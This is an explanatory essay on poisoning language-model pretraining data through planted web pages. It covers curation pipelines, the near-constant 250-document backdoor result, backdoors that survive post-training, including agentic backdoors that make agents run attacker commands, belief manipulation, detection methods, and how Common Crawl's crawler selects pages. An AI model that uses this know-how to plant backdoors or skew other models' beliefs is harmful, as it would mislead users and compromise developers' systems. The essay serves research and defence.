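# Poisoning pretraining data through planted web content: the practical barriers

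## How web pages become pretraining text, and what poisoning means

Pretraining data poisoning is an attempt to change how a future language model behaves by planting text where its developers will collect it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that developers copy from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that a stranger can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit, or fill a website with a billion words of anything. But a published page must pass through several steps that the publisher does not control before it can change a model.

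### Pretraining and its corpora

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The developer assembles a very large body of text, the corpus, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model goes through the corpus, which nobody has labeled as true or false, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable.

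Learning to continue text produces general abilities because so many tasks can be written as text to continue. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The cat sat on the mat translated to French is", which a model can continue well only by translating. Models also learn facts this way. A model trained on thousands of pages about the size of Texas will complete a sentence on the subject as those pages did, and if most of them were wrong, it will probably be wrong too.

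Pretraining corpora usually contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). FineWeb, a public English corpus from the company Hugging Face, held 15 trillion tokens when Penedo and colleagues described it in 2024, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts it at more than 18.5 trillion.

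Most open corpora of this kind start from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that has been running since 2007. Its crawler is a program that automatically fetches and stores web pages. Roughly once a month, the organisation releases a snapshot, a copy of the pages as they stood when the crawler fetched them. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. The crawler does not collect pages behind a login, which leaves out much of social media.

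Penedo and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawls, which takes money and expertise that most groups lack. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, name nine open corpora that derive from Common Crawl and add that the web portions of GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM are also based on it. For GPT-3, a published description of the dataset supports this. Much less information is public about its successors, since developers tend to treat their data recipes as trade secrets.

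The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released its Olmo 3 models together with their training data, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how Ai2 made that data. The main pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, contains 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of the tokens directly, and another 2.6% come from mathematical web pages taken from Common Crawl through a separate collection, which brings its total share to about 79%. Academic PDFs make up 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

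Someone reading day and night at an ordinary pace would need about thirty thousand years to get through Dolma 3 Mix, which is why Zhang and colleagues call pretraining data "to some degree unverifiable". Programs can sort the data, but people can read only a small sample of it.

### From a published page to the corpus

Suppose a plumber publishes a page on a public website explaining how to fix a dripping tap. To end up in Dolma 3 Mix, the page has to pass through several steps. Common Crawl's crawler finds the address, fetches the page and stores its raw code in that month's snapshot. An extraction program strips out the menus and formatting and keeps the running text. Filters then discard the page if, for instance, its address is on a blocklist, its text is very short or very repetitive, or its language is not English. Deduplication removes it if the same or nearly the same text survives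 elsewhere in the collection. Classifiers assign the page a topic and a quality score that ranks it against other pages on that topic. Finally, a sampling step leaves the page out, includes it once, or repeats it up to seven times if it scored near the top.

Engineers call this whole sequence a curation pipeline. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion stored documents from Common Crawl and ended with 3.15 billion in the final mix, or about one in eighty. A distinct page had a better chance than that on average, because many of the stored documents were the same pages fetched again month after month. The chance also depended on content, so a clear explanation of plumbing was more likely to be kept than a page of repeated sales phrases.

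A planted page must also be crawled before the data cut-off. For Olmo 3, released in late 2025, the Olmo team used 104 Common Crawl snapshots ending on 31 December 2024. The separate Wikipedia portion has an earlier cut-off of March 2023. A page published in February 2025 to influence Olmo 3 would have missed the web portion altogether. It might still reach a successor model if it stayed online until a crawler collected it.

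### What counts as poisoning

Data poisoning means manipulating a model's training data to change what the model does. The manipulator is usually an outsider, who poisons pretraining data by planting a document, meaning a page or passage put online so that it will enter the training data. Intent separates poisoning from ordinary contamination. If a newspaper prints a false story for its human readers and the story ends up in a corpus, nobody has poisoned the data, even though training processes the story exactly as it would a planted document. Propaganda outlets are hard to judge largely because it is hard to tell from the text alone whether they intend to influence models.

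Zhang and colleagues sort the attacks by what the attacker wants the finished chatbot to do, and their most important distinction is whether the attack needs a trigger.

A poisoning attack that uses a trigger is called a backdoor. The attacker picks an unusual string of characters and plants documents that link it to a particular behaviour. The string never appears in normal use, so the model behaves as it should. When someone puts the string into the model's input, the model produces the planted behaviour. In the simplest version, denial of service, the trigger makes the model produce gibberish. Other versions make the model repeat its confidential instructions or comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A developer who doesn't know the trigger sees no sign of the backdoor, and there are too many possible triggers to test them all.

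Belief manipulation works without a trigger. The attacker wants the model to favour a claim or an entity whenever the subject comes up, for example by recommending HP printers over Epson, one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, or by saying that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Every user who asks about the subject gets the altered answer, whereas a backdoor affects only conversations that contain its trigger string. This makes the manipulation easier to notice in principle, but also easier to dismiss as an ordinary model error or odd preference. The attacker's text must also compete with the large amount of text already on the web about a subject such as the length of the Nile, whereas nobody else has written about a private trigger string.

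In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) distinguish attackers by motive. Some want to reach the people who use a model, and treat it as a channel for claims or recommendations. Others want to make the model itself worse or less safe. Belief manipulation mostly serves the first motive and denial of service the second, though the match is loose. For instance, a publisher might want chatbots to produce gibberish instead of reproducing his copyrighted articles, which is a fairly defensible motive.

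### Three routes from a web page to a chatbot's answer

Pretraining is the slowest of the ways a web page can affect what a chatbot tells its users.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations, on pairs of better and worse answers, and with rewards for good results. Web text can enter at this stage too, but it has to get past people who are choosing material for a purpose. Zhang and colleagues observe that tampering with post-training data would be more potent than tampering with pretraining data, but also harder, because companies often check post-training data by hand and curate it heavily.

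Newer training methods may loosen that a little. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research assistant that learned entirely in simulated search environments, where a model practises finding answers in a collection of documents. The researchers own those environments, so an outsider's page could affect the training only if they chose to include it.

The line between the two stages is also not sharp. After the main pretraining run, the Olmo team trained the base model on a further 100 billion tokens of more selective data, a step they call midtraining. High-scoring Common Crawl pages make up 22.5% of that mixture, and another 5.9% consists of question-and-answer pairs that the team generated from Reddit. The model can therefore be trained on a high-scoring page a second time, near the end of base training and as part of a much smaller dataset.

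Retrieval involves no training, so it leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a user asks a question, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine, receives the text of several pages, and uses that text to write its answer. A page can influence answers within hours of publication if the search engine has indexed it, and its influence ends when it drops out of the results.

Users usually cannot tell from the wording which route a claim took, but dates sometimes show it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 with a knowledge cut-off of 30 September 2024. If that model describes something that happened in the spring of 2025, the information came from the user or from retrieval, not training. A claim that was already online in 2023, however, could have arrived by any route. Turning search off and asking again is a better test. Where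 the corpus is public, as with Olmo 3, anyone can also search it for the text.

Public writing about AI often blurs the distinction between training data and live web search, even when it comes from people close to the data. In a 2025 blog summary, Common Crawl warns that many website owners "unknowingly block their sites from AI search" when they turn its crawler away. But that crawler fills a monthly archive that others use for training. A chatbot that searches the web generally uses a search provider's own, constantly refreshed index, so a site missing from the archive can still appear in the chatbot's answers.

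This mistake is fairly harmless for marketers, but in a report on propaganda it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose testers ask a chatbot questions with live search on, and it repeats a false story and links to the site that invented it. This shows that the search results contained a bad page and that the model relied on it, but it shows nothing about the training data. A headline announcing poisoned training data would credit the propagandist with a success they may never have had and lead defenders to work on the wrong problem. A search provider can drop a bad site the same day. Graf and colleagues note that a developer who finds poison in a pretraining corpus may have to retrain the model from scratch.

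The routes can also work together. Zhang and colleagues imagine a publisher who first gets a gibberish trigger into pretraining data and then puts the same string on his own pages. A chatbot that later retrieves one of those pages would malfunction when it read the trigger, but only if the earlier poisoning had succeeded.

### Where a planted page can fail

Researchers have studied pretraining poisoning under two different assumptions about the attacker. Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker can already insert documents into the corpus, up to a fixed limit, and ask what happens to the model. Their usual limit is 0.1% of the corpus. In Dolma 3 Mix, that would be almost six billion tokens, or about four million web pages of average length. Graf and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the corpus and can only use the web as any member of the public can, and they ask how much of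 the attacker's text would reach the corpus. Reports that give an alarming answer to the first question without addressing the second make poisoning look easier than anyone has shown it to be.

What connects the two is the inclusion probability, the chance that a planted document ends up in the final corpus. Graf and colleagues break it into factors for text that an attacker places on other people's pages:

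P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, given injectable) × P(not filtered, given captured and injectable)

"Injectable" means that the attacker can get text onto the page. "Captured" means that the text is still there after crawling and extraction. "Not filtered" means that it survives the remaining curation. Because these factors multiply, the inclusion probability is near zero if any one of them is. In a hypothetical case where one page in ten accepts the text, half of the accepted texts survive extraction and a fifth of those pass the filters, the inclusion probability is 1%, and the attacker must try a hundred pages for every document in the corpus. Getting a few hundred documents in, the figure that Graf and colleagues take from earlier work, would then require trying tens of thousands of pages.

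The formula leaves out three things. It starts from pages the crawler already visits, which suits an attacker who writes on other people's sites, but someone who sets up a new site must first get it crawled. Paris et al. stress that if the crawler never fetches an address, no later step can recover the page. The formula also doesn't account for timing, and a planted text is useless if a moderator deletes it before the crawler arrives. Finally, it stops at the corpus, while the attacker wants an effect that survives post-training and shows up in conversations with users.

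Not every attacker has to get past every barrier. An attacker who takes over a web address that a corpus already lists does not need to wait for a crawler to discover it, and one who edits a source that nearly every developer includes can worry less about the filters. A government with hundreds of sites and years to spend can accept a success rate too low for a lone prankster. So the practical questions are which of these steps usually stop a planted page, and who has the means to get past them.

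## How many planted documents a model needs, and whether the effect lasts

The estimate of a few hundred documents comes from an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted the same denial-of-service backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish, in models of very different sizes. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest model, with 600 million parameters, and the largest, with 13 billion.

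Researchers had previously set the dose as a percentage of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1%. On that measure, large models would be fairly safe, because the attacker's workload would grow with the corpus. The largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiment had 260 billion tokens, so a 0.1% dose would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. Their attack needed 250 documents, which one person can produce.

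### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the corpora ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more data. The team also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount, which made the smallest corpus 6 billion tokens.

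The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger string, then several hundred random tokens.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

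The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500 documents it appeared earlier and varied less from run to run. Anthropic's charts accompanying the paper suggest that 250 was closer to the minimum needed for the smallest model, which developed the backdoor last and ended with a perplexity rise of about 240, compared with around 400 or more for the larger models.

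The share of the largest corpus that these documents occupied is tiny:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens each = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The 250 planted documents made up about 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's corpus. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus of 12 billion tokens, more than twenty times as much, but the backdoor worked no better there. If 250 documents also sufficed for a corpus the size of Dolma 3 Mix, their share would be about 0.000007%, but Souly and colleagues did not test a corpus near that size.

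### Why a bigger corpus gives so little protection

Adding clean text to a corpus spaces the poisoned documents further apart but does not correct what the model learns from them. Each poisoned document adjusts the weights when the model trains on it, and the clean documents never contain the trigger, so they offer no competing example of what should follow it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which Souly and colleagues think may offset whatever dilution the extra clean text does cause.

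If this is right, a backdoor should appear after a model has seen a certain number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came with them. Anthropic's charts roughly match this prediction. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250, whether its corpus was half the standard size, the standard size or double it.

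Souly and colleagues checked the result on a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had released copies from several points in its training. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples. The main exception was when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, which made each one less effective. They hypothesise that a model may need a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour.

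Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

However, the number needed depends on what the attacker wants. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers tried to make an agent, a model that operates software by itself, issue hidden commands to its tools. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, 161 times with different data mixtures. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The count again mattered more than the share, but the number needed was much higher.

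Model size does not predict how many planted documents are needed either. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares several kinds of backdoor in models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and finds no consistent pattern. A backdoor that stopped models from refusing requests worked 72 to 82% of the time at 8 and 12 billion parameters but was weak at 4 billion and below. Another, which changed the sentiment of answers, worked at most of the smaller sizes but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion.

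Some theory fits the near-constant document count. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and gives those points the wrong label. If the neuron's internal features are fixed in advance, the attack's success depends on πα², so cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times stronger. If the neuron can learn its own features, it develops one that responds to the trigger, and success depends on πα⁴, so the same cut requires a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger.

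The same ability that lets neural networks learn useful patterns therefore lets an attacker offset dilution with only a slightly larger trigger. Because the trigger must still grow, the theory explains only part of what Souly and colleagues saw. Seddik and Seddik confirmed the difference on synthetic data and small image collections, but whether their result carries over to language models is an open question.

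An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, rather than only when a trigger appears, has to consider the poisoned share of the training data, and 250 documents would be far too few to have a noticeable effect. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with increasing amounts of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The decline, Δ, followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training.

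### What the 250-document result leaves open

Models with thirteen billion parameters are small compared with the leading commercial models, and Anthropic says that it remains unclear how far the trend will hold at larger sizes. The backdoor also only made models produce gibberish, which is relatively harmless. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a base model, without first training every model to be an assistant. Anthropic notes that earlier work had found it harder to make models write insecure code or bypass their safety training.

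Like Zhang and colleagues, the researchers put the poisoned documents directly into their own corpus, so the experiment did not test whether pages planted on the web would reach the training data. Anthropic considers that step the attacker's real difficulty. It says attackers are limited less by the number of examples than by "the actual process of accessing the specific data they can control", and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer.

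The main point is sound, but I expect that last point is only roughly true, since the experiment didn't compare one enormous page with many short ones.

 Graf and colleagues put the chance that a planted comment gets into the corpus at about 0.13%.

### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison added during pretraining survives post-training. In 2024 they trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers.

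The gibberish backdoor survived both steps, and some of the finished chatbots produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger. The backdoor that makes a model repeat its confidential instructions also survived. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it extracted more text than a handwritten attack did from clean models.

The jailbreak, which was meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety training. The trigger still changed the model's behaviour, but usually by making it produce incoherent text. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had reported earlier in 2024 that safety training failed to remove their backdoors, but they had installed those backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on large amounts of malicious data.

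Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poisoned text. It still worked at 0.001% of the corpus, or one million tokens, but had no clear effect at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues later found a similar range, with failure at about 168,000 tokens and success at 420,000. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether the effect depended on the amount of poisoned text or its share of the corpus.

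Souly and colleagues ran a small persistence test on the Pythia models that a backdoor had made switch to German. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned the models on examples that answered German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples cut the success rate sharply but not to zero. This is encouraging, but the examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't always write them.

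In the most demanding test so far, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make agents that carry out commands on a computer download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on only clean data, using SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

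The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without further action by the attacker. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command.

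At 4 billion parameters, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the rare string on 10.5%. At 0.6 billion, the figures were 13.1% and 2.1%. Models of every size were trained on the same number of poisoned documents, so the larger models were more vulnerable when that number was fixed. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger.

But those results used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure is very noisy, since it comes from a single model and a run with twenty times as many poisoned documents scored lower, at 0.8%. The team did not report results for the file-path trigger with small numbers of documents. Gibberish attacks worked reliably with 250 documents, but ten times as many produced a dangerous command only occasionally,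 which is a good reason not to apply the 250 figure to every attack.

### Shifting a preference without a trigger

Graf and colleagues studied belief manipulation using text like that posted in comment sections. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company in each of three rival pairs (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the corpus, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations.

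They tested each model on 20 unseen questions per pair, comparing the probability it gave to an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The table gives the rise over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | After SFT, 0.001% | After SFT, 0.01% | After SFT, 0.1% |
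|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

For example, before fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model at the lowest poisoning rate favoured the attacker's choice 63.7% of the time, against 52.5% for the clean model, a shift of 11.2 points. Fine-tuning reduced the shift to 2.3 points. With so few test questions, a difference that small could be chance in any one model, although all fifteen fine-tuned models in the table lean towards the attacker's choice. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels from the planted text, the effect on the largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

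Graf and colleagues report the dose as a rate, but the corpora grew with the models, so the same rate meant more poison for a larger model. Multiplying each rate by the corpus size suggests that the absolute amount matters here too. About 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, at a tenth of the rate. From roughly 2.5 million poisoned tokens upward, the shift levels off near 20 points regardless of model size.

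The two kinds of attack still respond differently to dose. The gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, which is close to all or nothing. A preference has to compete with other text on the subject, and it changes gradually. Graf and colleagues also picked rivals between which the clean models were nearly neutral, so changing a model's answer to a settled question of fact should take a higher dose. Zhang and colleagues did plant false facts, but tested them only at 0.1% of the pretraining data.

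The difference in durability probably comes from what post-training covers. Clean conversations don't contain the attacker's trigger, so fine-tuning on them rarely changes how the model responds to it. They include many ordinary questions with balanced answers, though, and learning to answer those also changes how a model compares Boeing with Airbus. The failed jailbreak fits this explanation, since safety training directly trains a model to refuse harmful requests.

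The evidence isn't entirely consistent, however. Zhang and colleagues found that belief manipulation survived SFT and DPO at the highest dose. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents but less of the preference in Graf and colleagues' experiment. Both belief studies compared the probabilities of prepared answers, so neither shows how often a user would read a biased recommendation.

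### Finding or removing poison after pretraining

Standard tests are little help in finding a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks before post-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Searching the corpus helps only if the planted behaviour appears in it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation procedure to craft texts that taught a model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the corpus. They had to poison less than 0.005% of the tokens. They intended the method to let dataset owners show that somebody had trained on their data, and the probability of a false match was below 1 in 10⁵⁵. But an attacker could hide a behaviour in the same way.

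Defenders can also inspect the model itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. In two small models, it identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who knew about the method and controlled the fine-tuning could reduce its success to 0 of 16 without weakening the backdoor. Someone who only plants web pages doesn't have that control, but Khilar tested backdoors from fine-tuning, so the method's performance on pretraining poison is unknown. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also mentions methods that recover triggers just by running the model, and warns that triggers that vary between inputs remain hard to detect.

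A developer can also try to weaken a backdoor by continuing to train on clean data. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia models, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Fine-tuning was more effective. When all the poison came at the start, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

For agents, Hu and colleagues instead recommend monitoring the model's actions. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must eventually issue the harmful command, and the system around it can block that command, run it in an isolated environment or ask a person to confirm it. This requires extra checking. *SilentCall* proposes a fast classifier that passes suspicious tool calls to a slower, more careful judge, and it passed on 42.9% of the calls in the researchers' test mixture.

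Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers also measure their own exposure by putting harmless backdoors into large pretraining runs, at several doses, and checking which ones survive to the end of training. This would show how many planted documents it takes to backdoor a commercial-scale model, which outside researchers can't afford to find out.

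## How crawlers find and store a page

Common Crawl's crawler nearly always has to find and store a planted page before the page can enter an open corpus. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl pages make up 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb. Common Crawl publicly explains how it chooses pages, so outsiders can work out which ones it is likely to miss.

### Where the addresses come from

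A crawler can fetch only the addresses it knows. Common Crawl keeps its known addresses in a database called the CrawlDb and draws each month's crawl from it. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides by one of the organisation's engineers, describes three sources for the addresses. About 4 billion were links on pages in the preceding crawl. Another 1.5 billion came from a one-day crawl just before the main one, which started at the home pages of 40 million sites and followed links outward for nine rounds. The remaining 4 billion came from sitemaps, files in which a site lists its own pages for crawlers.

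A new site that nobody links to is missing from the first two sources, and a sitemap does little to help it. The crawler always looks for new addresses at top-ranking domains but only sometimes at lower-ranking ones. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a sitemap makes crawling more effective "if our crawler visits". So a new site usually depends on a link from somewhere else. One site owner, writing in Search Engine Journal, found that the crawler had reached one of their articles through a newsletter link, and that the archive had stored it under an address that included the newsletter's tracking codes.

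A crawl may not fetch a page even if other pages link to it. In Nagel's figures, an average monthly crawl captured 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. A following crawl of the same size could have fetched at most 12% of those addresses. Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked on the project's mailing list how much of the open web the archive covers, and Henry Thompson answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Software can generate new pages without end, so the web has no fixed size against which to measure coverage.

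### How Common Crawl ranks sites

Since 2017, Common Crawl has used a measure called harmonic centrality to decide which sites get priority. Common Crawl describes it as how close a domain is to all the other domains in its web graph, a map of which domains link to which. The usual formula is:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x), summed over every other domain y

Here d(y, x) is the number of links a reader must follow to get from domain y to domain x. A domain that has no path to x adds nothing. Suppose one blog links to a new site, ten other domains link to that blog, and no domain links to those ten. The new site's score is 1 + 10 × ½ = 6. If 40 million domains are four links away from a well-known site, those domains alone add 10 million to its score.

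This makes it hard for a closed group of sites to gain a high rank. If a thousand spam sites all link to one another and nobody else links to them, none can score above 999. In the slides, Nagel describes harmonic centrality as more robust against link spam than PageRank, the older measure that Common Crawl used until 2012.

Pages can also get in without a high score. In October 2017, the crawler captured 56 million pages from 70,000 domains in a spam cluster, and these pages made up 1.5% of that crawl. Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it visits per domain and by looking for low-ranking domains with implausibly many subdomains or outgoing links. Once its engineers identify a few sites in a cluster, they can easily find the others because the sites link to one another. Nagel is relaxed about the remaining spam because spam is part of the web, which the archive is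 meant to sample.

A domain's rank also sets its page budget, the maximum number of its addresses that the crawler will consider. In 2022, the limits for the highest-ranking domains were 35 million addresses per domain and 150,000 per host. (A host is a named part of a domain, such as blog.example.org within example.org.) For domains ranked below 64 million or new to the crawler, the limits were 1,000 addresses per domain, 800 per host and six subdomains. Limits for domains in between followed a logarithmic scale.

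Those limits may have changed slightly since then. In October 2024, Nagel wrote in a reply to Allison (2024), *URL seeds?*, that the approach was the same apart from minor changes to weights and thresholds. In June, Burns (2026) wrote in a Common Crawl announcement, *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, that harmonic centrality still set crawl priority.

### When the crawler comes back

The crawler does not fetch every address in the CrawlDb each month. Nagel described the selection in a reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. Each address starts with a score that reflects its rank. The crawler adds a little for every day since it last fetched the page, and more if it has never fetched it. It subtracts a little for every day since it last saw the address, and a further amount if the last visit found the page missing or unchanged.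 It discards addresses below a threshold, then takes each site's remaining addresses from the highest score down until the site's budget runs out. An address drops out of the database if the crawler doesn't see it anywhere for 13 months.

A few pages score so highly that they appear in almost every crawl. Most others appear in some crawls and not others, for several possible reasons. Common Crawl (2026) explained in a July blog post that its crawler learns which pages rarely change and fetches them less and less often, which leaves more capacity for new and frequently updated pages. The site owner in Search Engine Journal found that one article appeared in only one of the last 12 crawls, possibly because it never changed.

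One capture can be enough for an attacker, because developers of open corpora usually combine many snapshots and deduplication would remove most of the extra copies anyway. If a moderator deletes a planted passage a week after the crawler's visit, the passage is still in that month's archive, and a developer who downloads the archive years later will receive it.

Sites that are already well connected have a large advantage. Paris et al., who work at Common Crawl, modelled its 2020–2025 crawls as repeated draws from a changing pool of domains. They found that about 40% of the pool behaved like a permanent core that every crawl reached, while the rest kept changing. They estimated coverage at about 0.78 per crawl, where 1 would mean that each crawl reached every domain in the pool. However, the pool contains only domains that the crawler's rules make eligible, and reaching a domain may mean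 fetching just one of its pages.

### What the crawler stores

Before fetching pages from a site, Common Crawl's crawler reads the site's robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of the site to leave alone. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl's obeys it. It also waits between requests to the same host, at least five seconds in Nagel's 2023 configuration, and slows down further if the server returns errors. Pages that robots.txt blocks stay out of the archive, and so do any links on them. Nagel gives the example of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose robots.txt told crawlers in general to stay out of its comment threads. The crawler also respects "nofollow", a label that tells crawlers to ignore a link.

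The crawler then asks the server for the page and stores the raw HTML, the code in which the page is written. It does not run JavaScript, which many modern sites use to load their text after the page opens. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab checked the archive for several pages that a Chinese influence operation had built with scripts and found only empty shells, according to its report *Pravda in the pipeline*.

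The stored page can also differ from what a local reader sees. Nagel notes that the crawler runs from a data centre in northern Virginia and sends a language preference for English, so a multilingual site may return its English version. He gives this as one reason the archive may contain too much English, which made up about 47% of pages in 2022. Burns puts the share at roughly 41% in mid-2026.

Many attempts to fetch a page fail. In Nagel's account, a typical list contained 4 billion addresses from 45 million domains, and the crawler fetched about 3 billion pages from 35 million domains. Some pages no longer existed, robots.txt barred the crawler from others, and some fetches failed because of network trouble or because one of the crawler's cheap rented machines had stopped.

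The crawler cuts off the end of any page over a size limit, which rose from 1 MiB (about a million bytes) to 5 MiB in March 2025. Ordinary pages rarely come near it. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl holds 371 TiB of uncompressed content, an average of about 190,000 bytes per page. But the attacker Anthropic imagined, who gets one page into the data and makes it longer, can add text only up to the limit.

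### A small new site against the page budget

Suppose a beekeeper registers a domain and publishes 200 pages about bees, and the only link to the site is on a local club's home page. The crawler has to fetch the club's page, extract the link and add the new address to its database. It may find the other 199 addresses only after it has visited the beekeeper's home page or read a sitemap, so it may not fetch those pages until a later crawl.

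The site's 200 pages fit within the 2022 page budget of 800 per host. If the beekeeper published 5,000 pages on one host, the crawler would consider at most 800 of them, or 16%. Adding pages beyond 800 would not increase the number considered in any one crawl.

But the budget is a ceiling, and most sites get much less. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains:

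2,140,000,000 ÷ 33,100,000 ≈ 65 pages per domain

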